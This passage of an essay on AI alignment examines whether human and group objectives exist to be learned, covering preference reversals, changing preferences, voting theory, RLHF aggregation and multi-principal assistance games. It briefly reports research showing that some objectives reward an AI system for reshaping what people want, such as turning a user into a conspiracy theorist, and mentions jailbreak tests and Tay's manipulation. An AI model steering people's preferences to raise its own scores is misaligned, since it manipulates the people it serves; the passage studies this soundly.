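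The economists David Grether and Charles Plott replicated the finding in 1979 with tighter controls, and *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study, calls it perhaps one of the most famous and wide-ranging anomalies in decisions under risk. It is less clear what the finding shows about preferences. Some economists now attribute much of it to random variation in people's answers, which produces a different systematic pattern under each method of asking. If they are right, a person could still have a stable preference that neither method measures accurately.

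### Arbitrary prices and swapped photographs

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that people with high social security digits offered considerably more for the same goods than people with low ones, yet almost everybody offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. They called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. The order of the prices was sensible, but their level depended partly on chance. Later attempts to reproduce such effects have often found much weaker ones, so these results don't justify concluding that most prices are arbitrary.

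*Choice blindness* is people's failure to notice that they were given something other than what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about one in eight of these trials, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The same group later found similar effects with jam, tea and answers to moral questions. These results are stronger evidence that people invent reasons than that they lack preferences, since participants may not have cared much which of two attractive faces they got.

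A machine that learns about the woman by asking her can't easily tell whether she already had a preference or formed it when asked. If she says she wants the shrub because it shades the bench, she may have thought of the shade only after hearing the question.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

Doubts that a fixed θ exists come from conceptual arguments as well as laboratory anomalies. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons, which people express with richer concepts such as beauty, health and honesty. Without those reasons, a machine is unlikely to predict which new options a person would endorse.

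They propose to model a decision in three stages:

1. The person *evaluates* the options in several separate ways. The woman may judge the shrub by its looks, by the work it makes and by her friendship with the neighbour who gave it to her.
2. She *commensurates* these judgements, meaning that she weighs them against one another. The weights depend on the context, and sometimes she can't find any.
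3. She *decides* on the basis of whatever ranking results, which may have gaps.

A person may care most about a garden's looks on a day when guests have admired it, and most about the work it takes after an afternoon of raking leaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a utility function can still be adequate for a limited task in which people are willing to make such trade-offs, but not for a person's life as a whole. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might understand both options perfectly and still be unable to rank them.

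Spizzirri draws a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights to discover, and the true utility function that the machine in an assistance game is meant to estimate doesn't exist. The machine's design assumes that a person has a utility function, so the machine can be uncertain only about which one. Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives separate doesn't help, because the machine must eventually choose one action, and its choice implies a weighting unless it picks arbitrarily or asks a person every time.

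The point about assistance games is right for the basic version, but a world model can also include uncertainty about whether a person has a definite wish at all. For example, a machine might assign a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the woman has a definite wish, equally likely to be for the shrub or for a lawn, and that she answers any question about it correctly nine times out of ten. It would assign the remaining 0.1 to the theory that she has no wish and agrees with whatever the question proposes eight times out of ten.

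She says yes to "Shall I keep the shrub?" and yes to "Shall I clear that corner?" If she has a definite wish, one of these answers is a mistake, so the likelihood of the pair is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she has no definite wish, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that she has no definite wish therefore rises from 10 percent to 44 percent, and to 85 percent if she gives the same two answers a week later.

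So the reduction can answer Spizzirri's objection better than the assistance game can. Whether somebody has a stable preference is a fact about her, and a machine can use evidence to estimate how likely it is. But an assistance-game machine has to choose actions by their expected value to her. If she has no definite wish, no action has such a value, so a machine that thinks this is 85 percent likely has no values to use for 85 percent of its calculation.

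### The process as the latent variable

Someone who thinks human objectives are just another unknown in the system's world model might reply that even a preference formed on the spot has causes, and that the system could infer those causes instead.

One account of how this works is *query theory*, which the psychologist Eric Johnson and his colleagues developed to explain why owners demand more for an object than buyers will pay. According to the theory, people search their memory by asking themselves one question at a time. The first question brings many reasons to mind, which make the opposing reasons harder to recall. Owners first ask themselves why they should keep the object, while buyers first ask why they should keep their money.

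The woman's case might then look like this. She knows *K* reasons to keep the shrub and *L* reasons to clear it away. She recalls 80 percent of the reasons on the side that the question mentions and 40 percent of those on the other side, and her answer follows the larger number. Her net leaning towards the shrub is

- 0.8*K* − 0.4*L* if the gardener asks about keeping it;
- 0.4*K* − 0.8*L* if he asks about clearing the corner.

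With five reasons on each side, her leaning is +2 after the first question and −2 after the second, so she says yes to both. With seven reasons to keep it and three to clear it, her leanings are +4.4 and +0.4, so she would keep it either way. If the machine has the recall rates and can measure how firmly she leans after each question, it can solve two equations for *K* and *L*.

Other accounts treat construction as *sampling*, in which she thinks of a few reasons at random and goes with the majority. If seven of her ten reasons favour the shrub and she draws three, returning each one before she draws the next, she will say "keep it" about 78 percent of the time. With nine draws, she will say it about 90 percent of the time. So she would give different answers on different days without having learned anything, and would be more consistent when she thought for longer. *Attentional shifts and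 preference reversals* describes a related family of models, in which people build up the value of an option from several inputs and their attention affects the result. Its eye-tracking data suggest that attention contributes to the reversals between the two kinds of bet.

Under these models, someone who knew the woman's reasons and how she recalls them could predict her answer to a question nobody has asked yet. Lichtenstein and Slovic did something similar when they used a theory of how people process bets to design pairs of bets that would produce preference reversals. The recall rates are assumptions about how she turns reasons into answers, so they raise the same difficulty as any other planner. Apart from that, *K* and *L* are ordinary latent variables.

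However, knowing *K* and *L* isn't always enough to tell what she wants. When there are five reasons on each side, the machine can fully explain both of her answers, and neither looks like the mistake.

### Recovering a preference from behind the answers

Removing the effect of the wording leaves *K* − *L*, but this may not be her real preference. Treating it as her real preference would resemble what economists who study human error often do. They count departures from standard rational choice as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification*. They argue that it implicitly pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, so that removing the errors the shell introduces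 should reveal the agent's preferences. They find this picture psychologically implausible.

Economic theory requires a student who chooses the P bet to put the higher price on it, so a student who prices the other bet higher must change at least one of his answers. But the theory doesn't determine whether he should change his choice or his price. If an inner agent had already settled which bet he prefers, an economist could look for its answer. Without one, he can become consistent by changing either answer, and his resulting preference depends on which one he changes.

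Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that, on the structural notion, economists can make sense of purified preferences without supposing that an inner agent already holds them.

This seems a fair reply to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't determine which consistent ranking to choose. Rationality might require the woman to settle on a ranking of lawns and shrubs without requiring any particular one. Until she settles, there may be no fact about whether a lawn or shrubs would serve her better. Counting reasons doesn't solve the problem, because *K* − *L* gives every reason the same weight, and she might care more about her friendship with the neighbour than about all the raking.

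Purification is more convincing when we can identify the mistake from something outside the person's preferences. The woman who believed the berries were poisonous was wrong about the berries, and anyone could correct her without deciding what she ought to value. When a person's answer changes with the wording of a question, the machine has no comparable way to tell which answer is wrong.

### When θ moves

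People also change their minds after settling on something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant knows what she wanted before and what she wants now.

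Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It resembles the decision processes behind assistance games, except that θ can change. The transition probabilities are

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the machine's action *a* can affect both the next state of the world and the person's next θ. In their model, θ covers anything that affects how she judges what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, which can evaluate any event, even one that happens while she has a different θ.

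The dynamics can depend on experience, context or both. For inference, this adds a sum to the earlier update. If the person acts and θ then changes, the machine's new belief is

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, a) π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ).

For example, suppose the machine is 80 percent sure, after the woman's latest remark, that she wants her shrub. Over a year, a person who wants it has a 10 percent chance of losing interest, and a person who doesn't has a 30 percent chance of growing fond of it. Next spring the probability will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the machine digs up the shrub in the meantime, the figure will be different, because people may stop missing a plant they no longer see. The same form of calculation applies to a healthy shrub that might fall ill between two inspections. The machine can therefore treat her wishes as part of the hidden state even if they change.

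### Three summers with a vegetable patch

Deciding what to do for the woman is much harder. Suppose she has always had a lawn but dreams of growing vegetables. A machine will plan her garden for three summers, and each summer she can have either the lawn or a vegetable patch.

After a summer with the lawn, she longs for vegetables and values a summer with a vegetable patch at +10. After a summer of digging, she is sick of it and values another at −10. She always values a summer with the lawn at 0. She starts out longing for vegetables. The machine knows all of this, so it has no uncertainty about her.

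Three ways of scoring a plan seem reasonable. The machine could judge all three summers by her *initial* preferences, since they reflect what she asked for. It could judge each summer by the preferences she holds *at the time*, since she has those preferences while living through it. Or it could judge all three by her *final* preferences, after the last summer, since by then she knows what they were like.

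| Plan | Initial self | Self at the time | Final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, patch, patch | **30** | −10 | −30 |
| Patch, lawn, patch | 20 | **20** | −20 |
| Patch, patch, lawn | 20 | 0 | **20** |
| Lawn, lawn, lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible plans, and the best under each score is in bold. Under her initial preferences, the best plan is to grow vegetables every year. Under her preferences at the time, it is to take a year's rest between vegetable patches. Under her final preferences, it is to grow vegetables for two summers and end with a lawn. The lawn makes her want to grow vegetables again, so she looks back with pleasure on both summers of digging, although she hated one of them at the time. The final score favours this plan partly because the plan leaves her with preferences that approve of it. Carroll and colleagues show that several natural objectives can likewise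 reward a machine for changing what people want.

They find the same three-way split in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it won't make him happy, and once he becomes one he can't bear it. A machine that serves his initial self always encourages him to write, one that serves his current self at each moment never does, and one that serves his final self encourages him until the last step and then stops.

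As with the two machines and the neighbour's cat, machines built on the three scores could share one world model, and so agree on the facts, and still plant different gardens.

### Looking for a neutral rule

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring, including these three. The most cautious allows a plan only if every self the person could become likes it at least as much as the machine doing nothing. In the garden, each summer with a patch lowers the weary self's score by 10, so if doing nothing leaves the lawn in place, the machine must leave it there forever. This protects the weary self, but the dreamer never gets any tomatoes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be of much use.

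Putting θ into the state, as the earlier sections did when they rewrote an unknown utility as a known one over larger outcomes, does not avoid the choice of a score. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring complete histories, there is an ordinary decision process, with the history as part of its state, that has the same best policies. But the proof takes the score as given, and each column of the table would produce a decision process with the same transitions and a different reward.

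They also give a reason to doubt that any general formula could choose the score. In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he hates the idea of beforehand but would welcome afterwards. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she will be glad of such nudges once she feels energetic. The two cases have identical states, payoffs and transitions, so a rule that uses only these must treat them the same way. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might approve of nudging Diana.

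A world model would include more than the numbers, such as the facts that Bob's new beliefs are false and that exercise is good for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, though they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Even with a complete description, somebody would have to choose a rule for which differences matter. A rule that a change of mind counts for less if it came from false information, for example, isn't another fact about Bob.

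### Weighing one self against another

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* is about how a person should make decisions when her values change over time. He proposes that she take a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest expected value by that average. The values of a self that disagrees with the others still count, but no single self determines the choice.

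Whether the machine should plant the vegetable patch depends on the weights. If the dreamer gets a weight of *w* and the weary self gets the rest, a summer with a patch is worth 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10. With *w* at 0.6, the machine should plant vegetables every year, and with *w* at 0.4 it should never plant any. Intermediate weights don't lead it to plant in some years and not others, because the same average applies to every summer. A rule whose weights changed as she did could recommend alternating, but somebody would have to write that rule too.

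Averaging the dreamer's +10 and the weary self's −10 also requires a common scale. Comparing a woman who wants a lawn with one who wants a shrub raised a similar problem, but here the two selves are the same woman, and she can remember one state while she is in the other. Her memory should help, although once she is sick of digging she may not judge fairly how much she used to want to dig.

The machine could ask her for the weights, but her answer may depend on which garden she has been living with. Suppose the Predictor forecasts that she would say 0.8 after a summer of lawn and 0.3 after a summer of vegetables. Both forecasts are true, and they lead to opposite gardens. The machine can ask her now and act on her reply, but, as with the choice of how to reflect, that settles the matter only if somebody has already given her present self the authority to decide. Giving her that authority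 may be the best policy, since she is the person whose consent the machine needs.

A guardrail that defines harm by her complaints requires somewhat weaker assumptions about her preferences than an assistance game does, because she may complain whether or not she has a stable wish. But the designers still have to choose which complaints count, since she might complain in the first month and be delighted by the third summer, or the other way round.

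Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of maximizing anybody's preferences. A good gardener who got a yes to both questions would point out the contradiction, explain what each option involves and leave the shrub alone for now. He could do this without believing that she has a hidden answer, because he would be relying on a shared idea of what gardeners owe their clients. For AI systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards.

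## Whether a group has an objective to be discovered

Suppose the garden belongs to nine neighbours instead of one woman, and they buy one machine to look after it for all of them. The designers could give the machine a prior over a single θ for the whole group and let it infer θ from what the neighbours say and do. This θ would be a *collective objective*, meaning a single ranking or value function attributed to a group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual definition of AI alignment leaves open whose values count. Whether the group has a collective objective for the machine to discover depends largely on what the neighbours disagree about.

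### When votes are evidence

The shrub is ill, and all nine neighbours want it to live. They disagree only about whether to spray it (A), prune it (B) or move it to fresh soil (C). Some treatments are more likely to save it than others, so there is a true ranking, and each neighbour's opinion is an imperfect estimate of it.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, analysed voting in this way in 1785. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, reconstructs his argument, beginning with two options. If each voter independently picks the better option with a probability *p* above one half, the option with more votes is more likely to be the better one. For example, if 100 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, a 55 to 45 split is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as it is if the majority is wrong. A majority of nine such voters would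 be right about 73 percent of the time, and larger groups would approach 100 percent. This improvement depends on the voters being independent, since nine neighbours who all follow the same gardening column provide little more evidence than one.

With three options, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose the neighbours vote as follows:

- four rank A over B over C;
- three rank B over C over A;
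- two rank C over A over B.

Treatment A beats treatment B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, so they don't identify a best treatment.

Young's solution is to calculate how probable these votes would be under each possible true ranking. Nine voters and three pairs make 27 pairwise judgements. Each judgement that agrees with the true ranking contributes a factor of *p*, and each one that disagrees contributes 1 − *p*. If the true ranking is ABC, 6 + 7 + 4 = 17 judgements agree with it. If it is BCA, 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 do. The odds of ABC against BCA are therefore (*p* / (1 − *p*))², which is 2.25 to 1 when *p* is 0.6. The last column of the table assumes that the six rankings were equally probable before the vote.

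| True ranking | Judgements that agree | Posterior at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 17 | 47% |
| BCA | 15 | 21% |
| BAC | 14 | 14% |
| CAB | 13 | 9% |
| ACB | 12 | 6% |
| CBA | 10 | 3% |

This is the same calculation as in the wet-grass example, with votes as the evidence instead of wet grass. Condorcet solved it for three options but apparently became confused about larger numbers, and Young worked out the general solution two centuries later. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that this solution is simple to state but hard to compute when there are many options.

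The answer also depends on how accurate the voters are. At *p* = 0.6, the probability that A is the best treatment is 53 percent, against 35 percent for B. At *p* = 0.51, the two probabilities are almost equal. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different rule, the *Borda count*, which gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Here A and B get 10 points each and C gets 7, so A and B tie. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option than majority voting does.

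If some neighbours know more than others, their votes should count for more. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Someone who is right 90 percent of the time should therefore get about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time.

Young thinks this approach fits any case where people share an aim but disagree about the means, such as a jury or the board of a central bank. The reduction works in these cases. The best treatment for the shrub is an ordinary latent variable, the votes are evidence about it, and the shrub's recovery would be further evidence.

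### The same votes about what to plant

Now suppose the shrub has died and the neighbours are voting on what should replace it. A is a lawn, B is a vegetable patch and C is a bed of roses. They vote exactly as before, so a machine using Young's method would again give ABC a probability of 47 percent. But the neighbours may just like different gardens, in which case there is no true ranking for the machine to estimate.

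Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In one, voters have their own preferences and voting is meant to find a good compromise. In the other, some options are better than others whatever anybody prefers, and each vote is a noisy estimate of how good they are. Conitzer and Sandholm ask which common voting rules could be the best estimator under the second view, if the votes are independent and equally noisy.

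| Voting rule | Can estimate the best option | Can estimate the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that give points for places, including Borda and plurality | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | No | Yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs | No | No |

Their test rules out a voting rule if an option can win in each of two batches of votes but lose when the batches are combined. An option that is the most probable winner given each batch must also be the most probable winner given both, because the likelihoods multiply. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, fails this test. In their example, *a* wins in each of two groups of thirteen voters. When the groups vote together, *a* has 8 first places while *b* and *c* have 9 each, so *a* is eliminated first.

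The choice of voting rule can't show whether there is a truly best option to discover. Suppose that a voter puts the truly best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Each step up doubles the probability, so the option with the most Borda points is the one most likely to be best. Suppose instead that no option is truly best, but every voter gains 2 units of welfare from getting their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last. The option with the most Borda points then produces the most welfare. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives the general theorem that a rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, if and only if it is the best estimator for some kind of noise.

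The two pictures lead a machine to different conclusions about people who are outvoted. Suppose 60 people choose a lawn over vegetables and 40 choose vegetables. A machine that assumes one shared θ, and voters who are right 60 percent of the time, would calculate odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, that the lawn is better for everyone, and would treat all 40 votes for vegetables as mistakes. A machine that allows each person a separate objective would conclude that 60 people want a lawn and 40 want vegetables.

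The system could test the first theory by asking everybody again. If the minority had made random errors, each person would have a 48 percent chance of changing their answer, whereas if the votes reflect tastes, nearly everyone would repeat theirs. Asking again can't rule out that people are consistently wrong about what is good for them, just as it couldn't identify the perfectly mistaken woman. Somebody who believes in moral facts might add that one garden is objectively better, but the votes would be evidence of this only if those facts influenced the voters.

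### Arrow's theorem

If the neighbours just have different tastes, perhaps a group ranking still follows from their individual rankings. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow set out modest conditions that a method of combining rankings should meet:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
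- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method meets all four conditions.

Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except the first, because with the nine neighbours it produces a circle. Young's method produces a ranking, but it breaks the independence condition. It puts the lawn above the roses because of how the neighbours feel about vegetables. If vegetables had not been an option, the roses would have beaten the lawn by 5 to 4.

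When the neighbours are deciding how to treat the shrub, it makes sense to use the votes about pruning. Six of the nine think spraying beats pruning, and seven think pruning beats moving the shrub. Together, these votes are indirect evidence that spraying beats moving, and they are stronger evidence than the one-vote majority for moving over spraying. But when the neighbours are choosing what to plant, there is no hidden ranking for such votes to reveal. The five who prefer roses to a lawn could reasonably object to losing the roses because of other people's opinion of vegetables.

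Groups can make decisions despite Arrow's theorem, and they can sometimes have something like a common wish. If the neighbours disagreed only about the size of the lawn, and each liked a size less the further it was from their favourite, the median favourite would beat every other size in a majority vote. That size would be a natural candidate for what the group wants, and a machine could infer it from the neighbours' individual wishes. When preferences don't have this structure, somebody has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up, and different choices can lead to different gardens.

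### Adding up how much people care

Arrow's conditions use only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, from 1955, also uses preferences about gambles. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody in it is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. Some people's weights could be zero, but if the group also prefers one option to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

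The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose 60 percent of the people who share a large garden value a lawn at 1 and vegetables at 0, and the other 40 percent value a lawn at 0 and vegetables at 10, perhaps because they rely on what they grow. Several reasonable rules then give different answers.

| Rule | Lawn | Vegetables | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who prefer it | 60% | 40% | Lawn |
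| Average value | 0.6 | 4.0 | Vegetables |
| Average value, with everyone's scale running from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Lawn |
| Value to the worst-off person | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The average is higher for vegetables whenever the minority's stake is more than 1.5 times the majority's. But people's choices don't show whether the minority's stake is 10 or 1. The woman's two possible wishes raised the same problem of scale, but it is harder to avoid here because all these people exist and the machine has to choose between them.

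Harsanyi thought that we compare people's welfare by imagining ourselves in their circumstances and with their tastes, and that human beings are similar enough for this to work. If he was right, the common scale might be one more fact about people. A world model could contain relevant evidence, such as the fact that some households would go hungry without their vegetables while the others would only have to walk to the park. Most people would accept that hunger matters more, but they would be relying on a view about which differences between people should count. The machine could not learn from anyone's choices how much one household's lawn should count against another's meal.

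Bargaining theory does not require the comparison. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose a woman wants a lawn and her neighbour wants vegetables, and each cares only about how much of the garden they get. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's solution gives each of them half. Multiplying her utilities by ten does not change the division, because it multiplies every product by ten. A machine that maximized the sum of their utilities would now give her the whole garden.

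But the solution depends on what each would get without a deal. If she would keep 40 percent of the garden and he would get nothing, Nash's solution gives her 70 percent. A machine could predict this agreement accurately and carry it out, but it would be serving her stronger bargaining position as well as their wishes.

### What training on comparisons adds up

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns scores that predict their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The usual method assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

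exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where *u* is a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what this method learns when the choices also depend on *hidden context*, such as who is choosing. They prove that, with unlimited data on all the pairs, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison.

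In the large garden example, the lawn wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so its learned score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average value of vegetables is 3.4 higher. If the minority valued vegetables at 1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be identical, but the lawn would have the higher average. No method that uses only comparisons can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that this limitation is general, and advise designers not to treat learned scores as average utilities.

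Their example is a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly pleases most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are like random noise that is distributed the same way for every option. Discounting extreme preferences isn't always bad either, since a system that gave them full weight could end up serving a few fanatics.

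Siththaranjan and his co-authors suggest learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A standard model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method, which scored each answer by the low end of its spread, cut this to 13 percent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

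The spread would remain even with unlimited data, because it represents disagreement rather than ignorance. A machine with a single θ could easily confuse the two. In the garden, a 40 percent chance that everybody wants vegetables gives the machine a reason to ask a few more people, but more answers won't help if it already knows that 40 percent of people want them.

### People who would rather mislead the machine

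The Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The lawn and the vegetables tied at 10 points. If the two neighbours who rank roses first, the lawn second and vegetables last claim to like the lawn best, it wins by 12 points to 10, which they prefer to a win for vegetables. The four who like the lawn best might also misreport theirs by ranking vegetables last. If only they do so, roses, their actual last choice, win with 11 points.

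Serving a group undermines one of the better reasons for thinking that a person's wish differs from a plant's disease. In the basic assistance game, the woman shares the machine's payoff, so she gains when it interprets her correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that this no longer holds when one machine serves several people. The machine maximizes the sum of their payoffs, while each of them cares only about their own. Someone who mildly prefers roses may act desperate for them so that the compromise shifts their way.

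The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost every method of group decision gives someone a reason to misstate their preferences. The exceptions are methods that limit the choice to two outcomes, methods that let one person decide, and random mixtures of these. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to machines that learn from demonstrations. They also give an efficient algorithm for computing the best misleading demonstration against a common type of learner, so people can't rely on manipulation being too difficult. They cite the real case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

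Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Someone who has to live with the flower bed they plant as a demonstration is worse off if they plant the wrong one. Suppose rewards are whole numbers up to M, and people care β times as much about the results of their own work as about what the machine does next. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when β is greater than M, everyone does best by being honest. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote with three people and three options, raising β from 0 to 1 reduces the share of preferences that give a voter a reason to lie from 1/3 to 1/9.

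A world model could include the fact that people lie. A machine that correctly modeled people's incentives and how strategic they were could discount their exaggerations. It would still need a rule for combining the preferences it recovered. Fickinger and colleagues use the sum of everyone's payoffs, and mention that the machine could instead maximize the payoff of the worst-off person.

### Alice, Bob and the colour of a cake

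Even people who agree on how to add up their utilities may disagree about the world. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

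If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy to sharing, because each expects to win what amounts to a bet.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't match this. The colour doesn't affect either person's utility, so once the robot sees the cake, it has no reason to treat red and green differently. It gives the whole cake to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. At the two boundaries the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but Critch and Russell show that however it breaks these ties, one of the two people is worse off than under the bet.

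A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Harsanyi's formula describes such policies only when people have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the weights must change as evidence comes in, with each person's weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, which is 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

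A machine with one prior over the world and one fixed group objective therefore can't in general give people with different beliefs the policy that is best by their own judgment. This is a serious problem for the idea of a group θ. However, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) show in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that such a policy is also the best policy for a single decision-maker facing a POMDP with one extra latent variable, which determines whether Alice's or Bob's whole outlook, including both beliefs and utilities, is correct. The changing weights are the posterior probabilities of the two outlooks.

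So the reduction can mathematically cover even this case, but only with a very strange prior that treats a red cake as evidence that Alice's wishes are the ones that count. Neither Alice nor Bob believes that, and a careful model of cakes and people would not include that connection.

It also isn't obvious that the machine should help them bet. Suppose LawZero's Predictor has seen the baker's order book and is 90 percent sure that the cake is red. It would forecast 27 for Alice and 3 for Bob, who accepted the policy only because he was wrong about the colour. If the machine told them both and they believed it, they would share beliefs and Harsanyi's formula would apply again. With equal weights, each would get half a cake. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already considered each other's opinions and still disagree, and they leave helping people share what they know to future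 work.

They worry more about disagreement between nations. If two countries can't agree on what a shared AI system should do, each may build its own, and a race between them would leave less time to make either system safe. So a policy that each country prefers by its own judgment could be worth having, even if it includes a bet that one of them will lose.

### Fair procedures

Even if the neighbours have no collective objective for a machine to discover, they can agree on a fair way to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people with widely different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

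In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", leave too much open when a system works in many settings and affects many parties. Following intentions, for example, doesn't settle whose intentions to follow when the woman wants a lawn and her neighbour wants vegetables. They also think these targets have the wrong kind of justification, because they neglect the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects. They propose that a machine should follow the principles that come out of fair processes.

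Disagreement about values also creates difficulties for existing training methods. According to MINT, their research group on machine intelligence and normative theory, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) examined crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of these methods gives good grounds for thinking a controversial answer is correct, or gives it political legitimacy. The kind of voting Condorcet described would provide such grounds if there were a correct answer and the voters tended to find it. A fair procedure is meant to provide legitimacy.

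Gabriel and Matija Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI. They build on contractualism, the view that moral principles get their authority from what people could agree to. A machine might predict what people would conclude from such deliberation, but somebody would have to specify how the deliberation runs, and people disagree about what makes a procedure fair.

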